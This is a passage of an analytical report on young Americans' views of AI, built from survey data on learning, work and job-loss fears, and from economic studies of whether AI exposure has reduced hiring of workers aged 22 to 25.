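| AI will hurt my ability to think carefully | 49 | 42 |

The share expecting AI to help them have new ideas fell by 11 points, while the share expecting harm rose by only 2. Most of the drop therefore went to the neutral answer, which gained about 9 points.

The share expecting AI to harm careful thinking fell by 7 points. Gallup says concern on this subject did not change significantly, although the drop is larger than chance would likely produce, given the margins of error for the two full samples. The survey gives no sign that this fear grew, so it is a poor explanation for the rise in anger.

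RAND found the opposite trend among students. The share who thought using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking rose from 54% to 67% during 2025, according to *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, from the school boards' association CSBA. *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) reports that the increase was largest among middle school students, from 48% in February to 68% in December. Gallup's sample includes many people who have left education and very few middle school students, which may explain part of the difference.

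The questions may also have made people think of different things, since Gallup asked how AI would affect their own lives, while RAND asked about AI and schoolwork. Some students may be thinking of classmates they consider lazy. In 2026, 41% of school students told Gallup that most or all of their classmates used AI when they weren't supposed to. Rogelberg's *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy* describes another survey, led by the Wharton business school, in which nearly 80% of Generation Z respondents said AI makes people lazier.

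The most widely reported result on learning needs careful reading because the survey question and the summaries of it are worded differently. Gallup asked how likely it was that AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster" would make it harder to learn in the future, and 34% answered "very likely" and another 46% "somewhat likely". Gallup's report describes these 80% as thinking that "using AI tools" will make it harder for them to learn. The Walton Family Foundation's press release, *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), describes the question as about "relying on AI to complete tasks faster".

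The actual question is narrower than either description. It is about AI built mainly for speed and doesn't mention AI built to explain or teach, so respondents could easily have pictured a chatbot that writes a student's essay. It also doesn't specify whose learning would suffer. Respondents could rate only how likely harm is, with no option to say that AI makes learning easier, and someone with a mild doubt could have chosen "somewhat likely."

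Far fewer people, 42%, expected harm when a more balanced question also let them answer that AI would help them think carefully or make no difference. Since 46% agreed that AI tools can help them learn faster, at least a quarter of Generation Z must hold that view and also think that speed-focused AI is likely to make learning harder. Both beliefs can be true if the effect depends on how a student uses AI.

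An experiment supports that view. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students were allowed to use AI. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, those students scored an average of 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

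Students who used AI mainly to explain things kept an advantage, while the gains faded for those who had it write for them. However, the students chose how to use AI, and only 9% of users, probably fewer than ten people, had it write for them. The experiment also gave students a fixed amount of time, whereas a student with a chatbot at home might finish the homework in ten minutes and learn less. A one-hour session can't measure the effect of doing that for years. Contractor and Reyes also cite an experiment in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test taken without it.

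Young people's fear that AI will harm their learning is therefore reasonable for some kinds of use, but the evidence does not support it for all. Heather Schwartz, a RAND author, worries about students skipping the difficult first step of an assignment, but she told Prothero that believing AI harms critical thinking is not proof that it does.

### Views of AI at work

Employed members of Generation Z have become more negative about AI in the workforce. In 2026, 48% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, up from 37% a year earlier, while the share who thought the benefits were greater fell from 20% to 15%. The 11-point increase is too large to be due to chance. It also matches the rise in anger more closely than the answers about careful thinking do, though the published figures do not show whether the same people changed their answers about both anger and workplace risk.

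Gallup also asked workers whether they would most trust work done without AI, with its help, or only by AI. Some 69% chose work without AI and 28% chose AI-assisted work. In 2025, 64% chose work without AI, a difference small enough to be chance. People had to pick one answer, so those who chose work without AI trust AI-assisted work less but may still find it good enough.

In 2025, at least two-thirds of Generation Z adults also preferred a human to an AI for each of five services at the same price, including those of a doctor and a financial adviser. Even among those who used AI daily, no more than 30% preferred the AI for any of the five.

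### Sex, race and school age

Within Generation Z, the racial and ethnic groups that use AI most tend to feel better about it. In the 2026 survey, about 60% of Asian respondents and 57% of Black respondents used AI at least weekly, compared with 52% of Hispanic and 47% of White respondents. In 2025, Asian and Black respondents were more likely to be excited than anxious about AI, while White respondents were more likely to be anxious. In 2026, Black respondents were also much less likely than their peers to believe that speed-focused AI would very likely make learning harder.

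Differences in attitude between the sexes are harder to explain by how much they use AI. In 2026, 54% of men and boys and 50% of women and girls used AI weekly, a gap that could be due to chance. Yet male respondents were much less worried about AI's effect on learning, and in 2025 they were more often excited than anxious about AI, while the reverse was true of female respondents. According to CSBA, RAND found that male and female students were equally likely to use AI, but 75% of female students and 59% of male students thought it harmed critical thinking.

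School students use AI more than Generation Z adults (56% weekly, compared with 48%) and worry about it less. Among school students, 74% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to harm learning, compared with 83% of the adults (K-12 Dive, 2026). The Up and Up, whose author receives support from the Walton Family Foundation, divides the generation at 22 and notes that the younger group is less anxious. It suggests this is because the younger group encountered AI at school and the older group did not. The younger group is also further from looking for a full-time job, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

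Pew's survey of teenagers found an even larger difference by age. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. Of these, 36% expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives over the next 20 years and 15% expected a negative one. When Pew asked adults about the same thing in February 2026, 20% of those under 30 expected a positive effect and 37% a negative one. The teenagers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than on their own lives, but slightly more still expected good than harm (31% to 26%).

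Pew surveyed the teenagers about four months earlier and reached them through their parents on a different panel, so the comparison with young adults is inexact. Still, the 22-point gap in personal pessimism is far too large to be due to chance, and it suggests that averages for Generation Z hide a large difference between teenagers and people in their twenties.

Teenage boys and girls used chatbots at similar rates, but 41% of boys and 30% of girls expected AI to be good for them, according to Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI*. Black and Hispanic teenagers used chatbots more than White teenagers did. A fifth of teenagers in households with incomes under $30,000 did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in households earning $75,000 or more. Among adults, by contrast, chatbot use is highest in upper-income families.

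Pew asked the teenagers who expected AI to harm society to explain why in their own words. Of these, 34% mentioned relying on it too much or losing critical thinking or creativity, and a quarter mentioned jobs. Only 26% of all teenagers expected harm, so about 9% of the whole sample gave the first reason and 6 or 7% mentioned jobs.

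## Young people's fear of losing work to AI

Most young adults in the United States think AI threatens their job prospects, though fewer than half of that group call the threat a major one. In November 2025, the Institute of Politics (IOP) at Harvard University surveyed 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29 through a randomly recruited panel, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Harvard IOP's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) reports that 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. The table gives the full answers from Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025).

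| Threat to own job prospects (%) | Major | Minor | None | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 26 | 33 | 23 | 16 |
| Outsourcing to other countries | 22 | 26 | 29 | 20 |
| Immigration | 14 | 17 | 48 | 18 |

AI leads outsourcing by 11 points overall, but by only 4 points as a major threat.

In the same poll, 44% of respondents expected advances in AI to take opportunities away from them and 14% expected AI to create opportunities for them, while 17% expected no change and 23% didn't know. Respondents were also more likely to think AI would make work less meaningful (41%) than more meaningful (14%).

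In the same poll, 52% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to help with assignments at work or school, so these fears don't come from thinking it is useless. Students who have seen a chatbot do their coursework well have good reason to wonder whether employers will need them.

College graduates were more likely than people who had no degree and were not in college to expect fewer opportunities (49% versus 42%), but they were also more likely to expect more (18% versus 11%). Among those who expected a change, 73% of graduates and 79% of the less educated group expected fewer opportunities. Young women were more pessimistic than young men (48% versus 40%).

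Among young people, 66% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans see AI as a threat to jobs, which Harvard IOP describes as a rare point of agreement between the parties. The share among all young people is 59%, which implies that only about 55% of independents see AI this way.

Harvard has published two more editions since then, but neither shows whether the fear has grown. The spring 2026 edition, Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026), did not repeat the questions on AI. It did ask 342 students at four-year colleges about the job market, in a question that mentioned the state of the economy but not AI, and 70% thought their classmates would find it difficult to get a permanent job.

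The autumn edition surveyed 2,024 people between 30 September and 7 October 2026. Of these, 64% considered AI replacing jobs a serious threat to their long-term financial security, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026). This doesn't show a rise from 59%, because the 2025 question was about job prospects and the 59% included people who saw only a minor threat. More young people saw a serious threat in the cost of living (79%), the power of large corporations (68%) and trade wars (68%), as Peck and Talev reported in *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (2026).

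### Does fear for jobs explain the wider concern?

Pew has twice asked whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, so its results show a trend. The question is about the country, not the respondent's own career. McClain and Park give the answers by age. The last column shows how much the share of people more concerned than excited about AI changed over the same two years.

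| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 (%) | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 (%) | Change (points) | Change in concern (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61 | 73 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66 | 74 | +8 | +4 |
| 50–64 | 69 | 72 | +3 | −9 |
| 65+ | 58 | 63 | +5 | 0 |

Young adults used to be less likely than people aged 30 to 64 to expect job losses, but they have now caught up. The two sets of changes are also closely correlated across age groups (0.98, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The under-30s had the largest increase in both, followed by people aged 30 to 49, 65 and over, and 50 to 64.

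This suggests a link between job fears and general concern, but four averages can't prove one. Four groups can be ranked in 24 ways, so the rankings of two unrelated sets of changes would match about one time in 24. The order is also uncertain because of sampling error. For the older groups, the change between two surveys has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, so the 3-point and 5-point rises in job pessimism could easily be in the wrong order.

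The match also disappears when we compare levels instead of changes. In 2024, expecting fewer jobs and being concerned about AI were almost uncorrelated across the four age groups. In 2026 the correlation was −0.71, mainly because people aged 65 and over were the most concerned and the least likely to expect job losses. Many of them have retired and may worry about other things, such as fraud. Still, expectations about jobs don't determine which age group is most concerned.

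In June 2026, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, and 55% were more concerned than excited about it. These totals don't show how many people held both views. The overlap must be at least 28% of adults under 30 and could be as high as 55%, so anywhere from about half to all of the concerned group could expect fewer jobs.

Even if pessimism about jobs does make people more concerned about AI, it probably explains only part of the rise in concern. If expecting fewer jobs makes a person 40 percentage points more likely to be more concerned than excited, the 12-point increase in job pessimism would have raised concern among under-30s by about 5 points, out of a total rise of 16. The effect could be larger if people who already expected job losses became more afraid of them, which Pew's question would not detect.

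Young people may have become gloomier about both jobs and AI because they have lost confidence in their own finances. Peck and Talev report that in autumn 2021, 39% of young adults expected to be better off than their parents and 17% expected to be worse off. By autumn 2026, 25% expected to be better off and 27% worse off. That loss of confidence could easily lead someone to answer both of Pew's questions more negatively. Dislike of AI could also cause fear about jobs, if people who dislike AI for other reasons come to expect the worst from it.

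Fear of job losses is common among Americans in general, so it may help explain why young people worry about AI, but it is a weaker explanation for how they differ from other people. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, commissioned a survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over in late 2025 from YouGov's opt-in panel. Of 20 possible harms listed, respondents were most often worried about job loss (64%), followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%). Job loss was the top fear in every state and in both parties. Anthropic does not report this fear by age.

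People are less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In a May 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, 68% agreed that AI would cause widespread job losses within ten years (Verasight, *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses*, 2026). But only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Gallup, 2026). A similar share of young adults, 26%, told Harvard that AI was a major threat to their prospects, although the questions differ.

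### Experiments with forecasts of job loss

If fear for jobs makes people more concerned about AI, giving them a reason to fear for jobs should make them more concerned about AI. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing who reads a forecast of job losses.

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Some of them read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no such timeline. Taken together, the forecasts made people more worried about unemployment caused by technology but did not change their support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

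Only the 2060 forecast, not those with nearer dates, significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, according to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an account from UC Merced, Menon's university. The researchers suggest that the later date may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. The survey took place in March 2024, and people might find a near date easier to believe now. Many participants had presumably heard similar forecasts already, which would have reduced the effect of reading another.

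A political message had a clearer effect on policy views. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The share was 6.7 percentage points higher among people who read an invented political statement predicting fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and they were 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when giving their reasons. An optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention by 2.6 points.

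However, the pessimistic statement also promised policies to protect workers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the promise. The statements had little consistent effect on which policies people wanted, and even the optimistic one slightly increased support for redistribution. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only around 3% did so when given a link.

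Information about people's own occupations may influence them more than a general forecast. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs, and this changed how much taxation and government support they wanted. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others (2025), who showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. The video affected support for measures such as an automation tax, but not for ordinary redistribution. The two results conflict on whether a personal threat makes people want more redistribution.

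Information can also reassure people. When Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labour market, their worries decreased. The information changed their policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed beforehand. The first version of the study appeared in July 2022, before ChatGPT, so its results may not apply to current fears.

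Beliefs about job losses may also affect political attitudes. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) reports a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to think AI replaces more work than it creates, and those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy. In an experiment with 400 Americans, people who read about AI replacing labour were less willing to engage politically with AI's future than people who read about it creating work. Together with Battiston and colleagues' results, this suggests that fear for jobs can make people want the government to act without making them more politically active themselves.

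There is little experimental evidence on young people's concern about AI. The main results of these studies cover job worries, policy views and political attitudes among adults in general, and do not measure whether job fears make people under 30 more concerned than excited about AI. A newer experiment, registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* and scheduled for June 2026, shows each participant one of three videos and also records whether they sign up for training. Its registry entry gives no results.

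### Knowing someone who lost a job to AI

Some young people may fear for their jobs because of what has happened to people they know. The news site Axios and the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 between 29 July and 4 August 2026. Talev's *Youth poll* (2026) reports that 3% said they had lost a job because their employer replaced them with AI. Another 24% said they knew someone this had happened to, and 61% said they didn't.

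A quarter sounds like a lot, but many people can know the same person. Suppose that employers had replaced 1% of people with AI, and that each respondent had 30 acquaintances chosen at random. The chance that none of the 30 had lost a job to AI would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 74%. The chance of knowing at least one such person is therefore

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26.

With 100 acquaintances, the chance of knowing someone affected would be 63%. Acquaintances often work in the same trade or for the same employer, so job losses would cluster in some circles and fewer people would know someone affected. Even so, 24% is compatible with a small number of job losses.

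The 3% figure is harder to reconcile with the 24%. If employers had replaced 3% of young people, about 60% of respondents with 30 acquaintances should know at least one of them. The figures would fit if respondents were thinking only of about nine close friends and relatives, or if the losses were very concentrated.

The 3% could also be too high. It represents only about 32 respondents, and if 2% of the sample had wrongly blamed AI or answered carelessly, the true share would be about 1%. Employees who lose their jobs seldom see how the company made the decision, and managers may have their own reasons to mention AI. Talev notes that research suggests AI has caused fewer job losses than the answers imply.

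Hearing about such cases has not made most young people less comfortable with AI. In the same poll, 71% said they were at least as comfortable with it as a year earlier. That includes people who were uncomfortable then and still are, so the result can be consistent with the rise in concern that Pew found. Young people's trouble finding work could also make stories about AI more believable. In the poll, 78% said it would be somewhat or very difficult to find a job if they were looking for one, and Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, told Talev that AI is an easy "faceless thing" to blame.

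### Why few young workers want to build AI skills

Golin and Rauh found that American workers who were more afraid of automation were also more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. But young office workers showed little interest in improving their AI skills in a June 2026 survey described in *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills* (Lin, 2026). Seramount, a firm that provides services to employers, surveyed more than 1,800 white-collar employees at American companies with at least 500 workers.

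| Share of employees (%) | Gen Z | Millennials | Gen X | Baby boomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in their current role | 58 | 63 | 67 | 60 |
| Want to develop or improve AI skills | 18 | 36 | 46 | 43 |
| Worry that using AI could make others question their skills | 22 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Gen Z employees, defined here as those aged 29 and under, used AI at work about as much as baby boomers did but were less than half as likely to want to get better at it. Some may simply feel they know enough already, since young chatbot users are more confident in their abilities than the oldest users are.

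Young employees were also less likely to say AI helped them work more efficiently (30%, compared with roughly half of their older colleagues). Junior employees may benefit less because they have simpler tasks or can't yet spot AI's mistakes, but the survey doesn't establish the reason.

Fear of looking incompetent is another possible reason for young employees' lack of interest in improving their AI skills. Only 27% of Gen Z employees felt comfortable admitting that they had used AI for a task, compared with between 47% and 53% of each older generation. But only 22% of young employees worried that others would question their abilities, while 82% did not say they wanted better AI skills. At least 60% therefore did not say they wanted better skills and did not have this worry, so it can't be the main reason.

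The worry has some basis. Lin also describes four experiments by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, with more than 4,400 participants. People rated employees who got help from AI as less competent, less diligent and lazier than employees who got other kinds of help or whose descriptions didn't mention help.

The penalty was about the same whatever the employee's age. Reif argues that it could still hurt young workers more, because senior employees have years of results to offset doubts about their ability. That is reasonable, but the study used descriptions of imaginary employees, so it can't show how managers would treat real ones over several years.

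Avoiding AI is also risky. The London School of Economics and the consulting firm Protiviti surveyed 3,001 professionals around the world, and 48% worried that colleagues would judge them for using AI too little, compared with 20% who worried about being judged for using it. In one of Reif's experiments, managers who seldom used AI preferred job candidates who didn't use it, while frequent users preferred candidates who used it every day. Young applicants usually can't know which kind of manager will read their applications.

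## Whether fear of job loss matches hiring and layoffs

Far more American workers expect to lose their jobs to AI than have lost them so far. The evidence for young people is more mixed. Employers seem to have laid off few young workers because of AI, but they have hired fewer in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists still disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

### How likely workers think job loss is

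Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked each person how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20% overall, 25% among people who used generative AI at work, and 18% among other workers.

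The last two figures cover different periods. Hartley and colleagues left the question out of the first wave, asked only AI users in the next four, and asked everyone in March 2026. The figure for non-users therefore comes only from March 2026, while the figure for users includes answers going back to 2025. If users grew more afraid over that period, the gap between the two groups in March 2026 was wider than 7 points.

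The respondents came from an opt-in panel run by the market research firm Dynata, so they are not a probability sample of American workers. The researchers did weight the answers by age, education and race, and they used attention checks.

Workers are also more divided than the averages suggest. About 53% of non-users and 40% of users put their risk below 5%. Users averaged 25%, so the other 60% of them must have averaged about 40%. Many workers see almost no risk and a smaller number see a large one, so a typical worker does not expect a one-in-five chance of losing their job. Some of the high answers may come from people who say 50% when they have no idea.

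Hartley and colleagues compare the 20% with figures for job loss from any cause, and conclude that fear of AI rivals the total risk workers perceive. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, workers expected a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason. A government survey put the actual rate at 16%. But both of those figures cover one year and the AI question covers two. If the risk is the same in each year, the yearly probability *p* satisfies

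(1 − *p*)² = 0.80, so *p* ≈ 10.6%.

That is lower than both benchmarks. A 16% yearly rate comes to about 29% over two years, well above 20%. But the paper's conclusion describes the 16% as a two-year rate, which makes the fear of AI look greater than the risk of losing a job for any reason.

Even 10.6% is high. Workers in 2024 expected 13% job loss from all causes, so AI would account for four-fifths of it. Workers may have become more afraid since then, but people probably also give higher answers when asked about one vivid cause than when asked about all causes together.

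### Why heavy users can fear more and still feel better

Hartley and colleagues found that, among people who used AI at work, each additional ten hours of weekly use was associated with a 3.2-point higher expected chance of losing their job. They compared people in the same broad group of occupations and adjusted for age, gender, race and education. The difference is small for most users, since half of them used AI for five hours a week or less.

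Their explanation is that people learn what AI can do by using it. Workers with above-median fear were more likely than less fearful workers to use AI for programming (17% versus 13%) and technology design (19% versus 13%), and less likely to use it for writing (34% versus 49%). A programmer who uses AI sees it do the central part of her job, while someone who drafts emails with a chatbot may see it as a help.

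Figures for single occupations only partly fit this pattern. Lawyers often use AI for writing, and those who used it put their risk at 11%, compared with 26% for software developers. But secretaries and administrative assistants also often use it for writing, and they put their risk at 28%. Only 26 of them took part, so that figure is very rough.

Careless answers could produce the same pattern. The fearful group picked less common tasks more often, including equipment maintenance (10% against 5%), and picked the most common one less often. People who click at random do this because they choose every task about equally often. Their risk estimates would also average near 50%, and they would report more hours of use than most people, which would link heavy use with fear. The attention checks should have removed some of these respondents but probably not all. Companies planning to cut jobs may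 also push their staff to use AI, which would raise both use and fear.

In Gallup's survey of Generation Z, by contrast, daily users were less anxious and more excited about AI than people who never used it. The two results are compatible because Gallup asked how AI makes people feel, while Hartley and colleagues asked whether it will take their job. A young programmer can enjoy working with AI and still expect her employer to need fewer programmers. Gallup's sample also includes school students, most of whom don't have a career yet and may use AI mainly for homework. Finally, a small minority of heavy users can raise the group's average estimated risk of job loss by a few points while most of the others feel fine.

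The British experiment by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia also suggests that feelings about AI and fears for one's job can change separately, since using ChatGPT improved only the feelings. This is slight evidence against the idea that using AI makes people fear for their jobs, though the participants used it for only a few tasks.

### Exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT

Hartley and colleagues used difference-in-differences to check whether the fears matched events. This method compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period.

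The researchers began with a published score for each occupation's exposure to AI, based on how many of its tasks a language model could make at least twice as fast without loss of quality. They then used their own survey to convert these scores into the expected share of workers using AI in each occupation. They did not use the actual share because struggling firms may push their staff to use AI, which would make AI look responsible for job cuts that would have happened anyway.

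They then gathered monthly figures for 85 groups of occupations. Job advertisements came from the data company Lightcast and ran from February 2021 to February 2025. The researchers' main measure of layoffs was the share of employed people who were unemployed a month later. This came from the government's Current Population Survey, which interviews the same people in consecutive months, and ran up to November 2025.

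Finally they compared the months before December 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared, with the months after. In simplified form, they estimated

outcome = usual level for the occupation + national level for the month + *β* × (exposure × after ChatGPT).

If advertisements for accountants fell by 20% and those for plumbers by 15%, the method would attribute the shared 15% decline to the economy and count only the remaining 5 points as a possible effect of AI. This works only if advertisements for both occupations would have changed by the same amount without ChatGPT. Hartley and colleagues found that layoffs in more and less exposed occupations had moved together before ChatGPT's release, which makes that assumption more believable for layoffs.

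An occupation with 10 points more expected AI use had 2.7% fewer job advertisements after ChatGPT's release, and its monthly rate of moving into unemployment was 0.14 points higher. Both differences were in the direction people fear, but neither was statistically significant. The estimates are imprecise, and the data are compatible with a fall of up to about 8% in advertisements and a rise of up to 0.37 points in the monthly unemployment rate of entry. About 1.1% of employed people become unemployed in a normal month, so that would be an increase of a third.

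The overall level of fear was nonetheless too high for the period the data cover. If 20% of workers lost their jobs to AI evenly over two years, about 0.9% would lose one every month, which would nearly double the normal flow into unemployment unless most of them found new work at once. That has not happened. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported in an article about Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who sees no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned a month earlier that AI might cause lasting job loss.

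The study provides less evidence on whether exposed workers are right to be more afraid than others. On average, workers in more exposed occupations put their two-year risk at 21%, and those in less exposed ones at 16%. Spread evenly over 24 months, the difference is about 0.26 percentage points a month. The study could not rule out a difference of that size between occupations 10 points apart in expected AI use.

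It is also too early to call these forecasts wrong. Workers surveyed in March 2026 were looking ahead to March 2028, and even the earliest forecasts run into 2027. Hartley and colleagues say they can't tell whether workers have correctly predicted future losses or misread their own experience with AI.

One of their checks gave a different result. When they replaced the exposure score with one that Anthropic built from how people use its chatbot Claude at work, 10 points more expected use went with about 11% fewer job advertisements, a statistically significant fall. They put little weight on this because a score based on actual use brings back the problem of struggling firms. Their caution is fair, but AI may still have contributed to the fall. Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory, the Anthropic economists who devised the score, found no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, according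 to the news site TechInformed. They did find tentative signs that hiring of people aged 22 to 25 had slowed in those occupations.

### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence about that age group comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The study follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

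| Employees | Change in employment, Nov 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 35–40, all occupations | +11% |

Young people's employment in the exposed occupations fell by 11%. If it had kept pace with employment among other young workers, it would have grown by 10%, so the shortfall was about 19% (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall is measured against that expected growth and does not mean that a fifth of young employees lost their jobs. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

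*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) has used different measures in different versions, which makes the gap look as if it has grown faster than it has. The first version, from August 2025, reported a 13% decline after adjusting for what was happening at each firm, and the November version raised this to 16%. On the simpler measure the researchers now prefer, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

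Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) originally presented the pattern as consistent with AI beginning to have a significant effect on entry-level workers. They now call their results descriptive and warn against reading them as estimates of what AI caused.

These results are consistent with those of Hartley and colleagues, who measured whole occupations. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the employees in the ADP sample. If they are a tenth of the workers in an occupation, a 19% shortfall among them lowers the occupation's total employment by only about 2%.

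The shortfall in young workers also came from less hiring rather than more people leaving, and reduced hiring doesn't show up as layoffs. A company with 100 young employees, a quarter of whom leave or grow out of the age group each year, stays at 100 if it hires 25 replacements a year. If it hires only 20 a year, it will have 95 after one year and 88 after three, without dismissing anyone. In the ADP records, the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure.

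Less hiring should mean fewer job advertisements, but Hartley and colleagues found no significant fall. Their data end in February 2025, 16 months before the ADP records do, and they counted entry-level and experienced jobs together. Advertisements are also an imperfect guide to hiring because companies sometimes post jobs they have little intention of filling.

For a student about to graduate, hiring figures matter more than layoff figures. Young people in Harvard's poll also reported fear about their job prospects. More evidence supports a fear of not getting hired than a fear of being laid off, though the hiring evidence leaves the cause uncertain.

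### Rival explanations for the shortfall

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, and companies may hire fewer beginners when borrowing is more expensive. Google economists proposed this explanation soon after the first version of the ADP study, according to Fortune (2026). Other possible explanations are that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, or that remote work makes beginners harder to train.

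Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms they could follow since 2018. The table shows how much the gap for 22- to 25-year-olds changed when the researchers compared occupations that were alike in other ways. Margins of error are at the 95% level.

| Adjusting for | Gap in employment growth (points) | Margin of error |
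|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | ±8 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 | ±10 |
| All three | −8 | ±11 |

Interest rates made almost no difference. The test may miss how the 2022 increases affected office jobs, because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 that mostly affected industries producing goods. But the shortfall kept growing after rates levelled off and began to fall.

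Over-hiring by technology companies is not enough to explain the gap either, since the result was similar when computer occupations or technology firms were excluded. A wider pandemic boom is a more plausible explanation, but the end of a boom does not explain why the decline continued after November 2022. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, returned to its earlier relative level by November 2022, and then fell another 17 or 18 points.

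Remote work explained only a little of the gap in the ADP records. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it explained much more of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found the link, so the difference in results probably comes from the data.

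Education is the most serious challenge to the view that AI caused the gap. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and the remaining 9 points could be due to chance. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. In occupations with few graduates, where this problem is smaller, young workers' employment still fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed.

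The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. The ADP sample contains few very small firms and too many exposed occupations, so the 19% probably overstates the national shortfall. But the national comparison stops in 2024, and most of the growth in AI use at work in the United States came after 2022.

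The strongest evidence that AI has reduced young people's employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic's Economic Index, which separates conversations in which Claude did a task for the user from those in which it helped the user do it. When the share of conversations in which Claude did the task was one standard deviation higher in an occupation, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 points lower. The link weakened steadily with age and disappeared among the oldest workers. Occupations where AI mostly helped showed no such fall. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

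### France and Canada

Two studies from autumn 2026 show that the American pattern is not universal. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), found that since late 2022 French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others, but it found no discernible drop in total employment. This is close to the ADP result, although France has a different economy and different employment law.

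Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian employers had also hired fewer young people in jobs with little AI exposure. This suggests that the job market is poor for beginners in general, and that AI may play only a small part. In the ADP sample, by contrast, the number of young workers in less exposed jobs grew.

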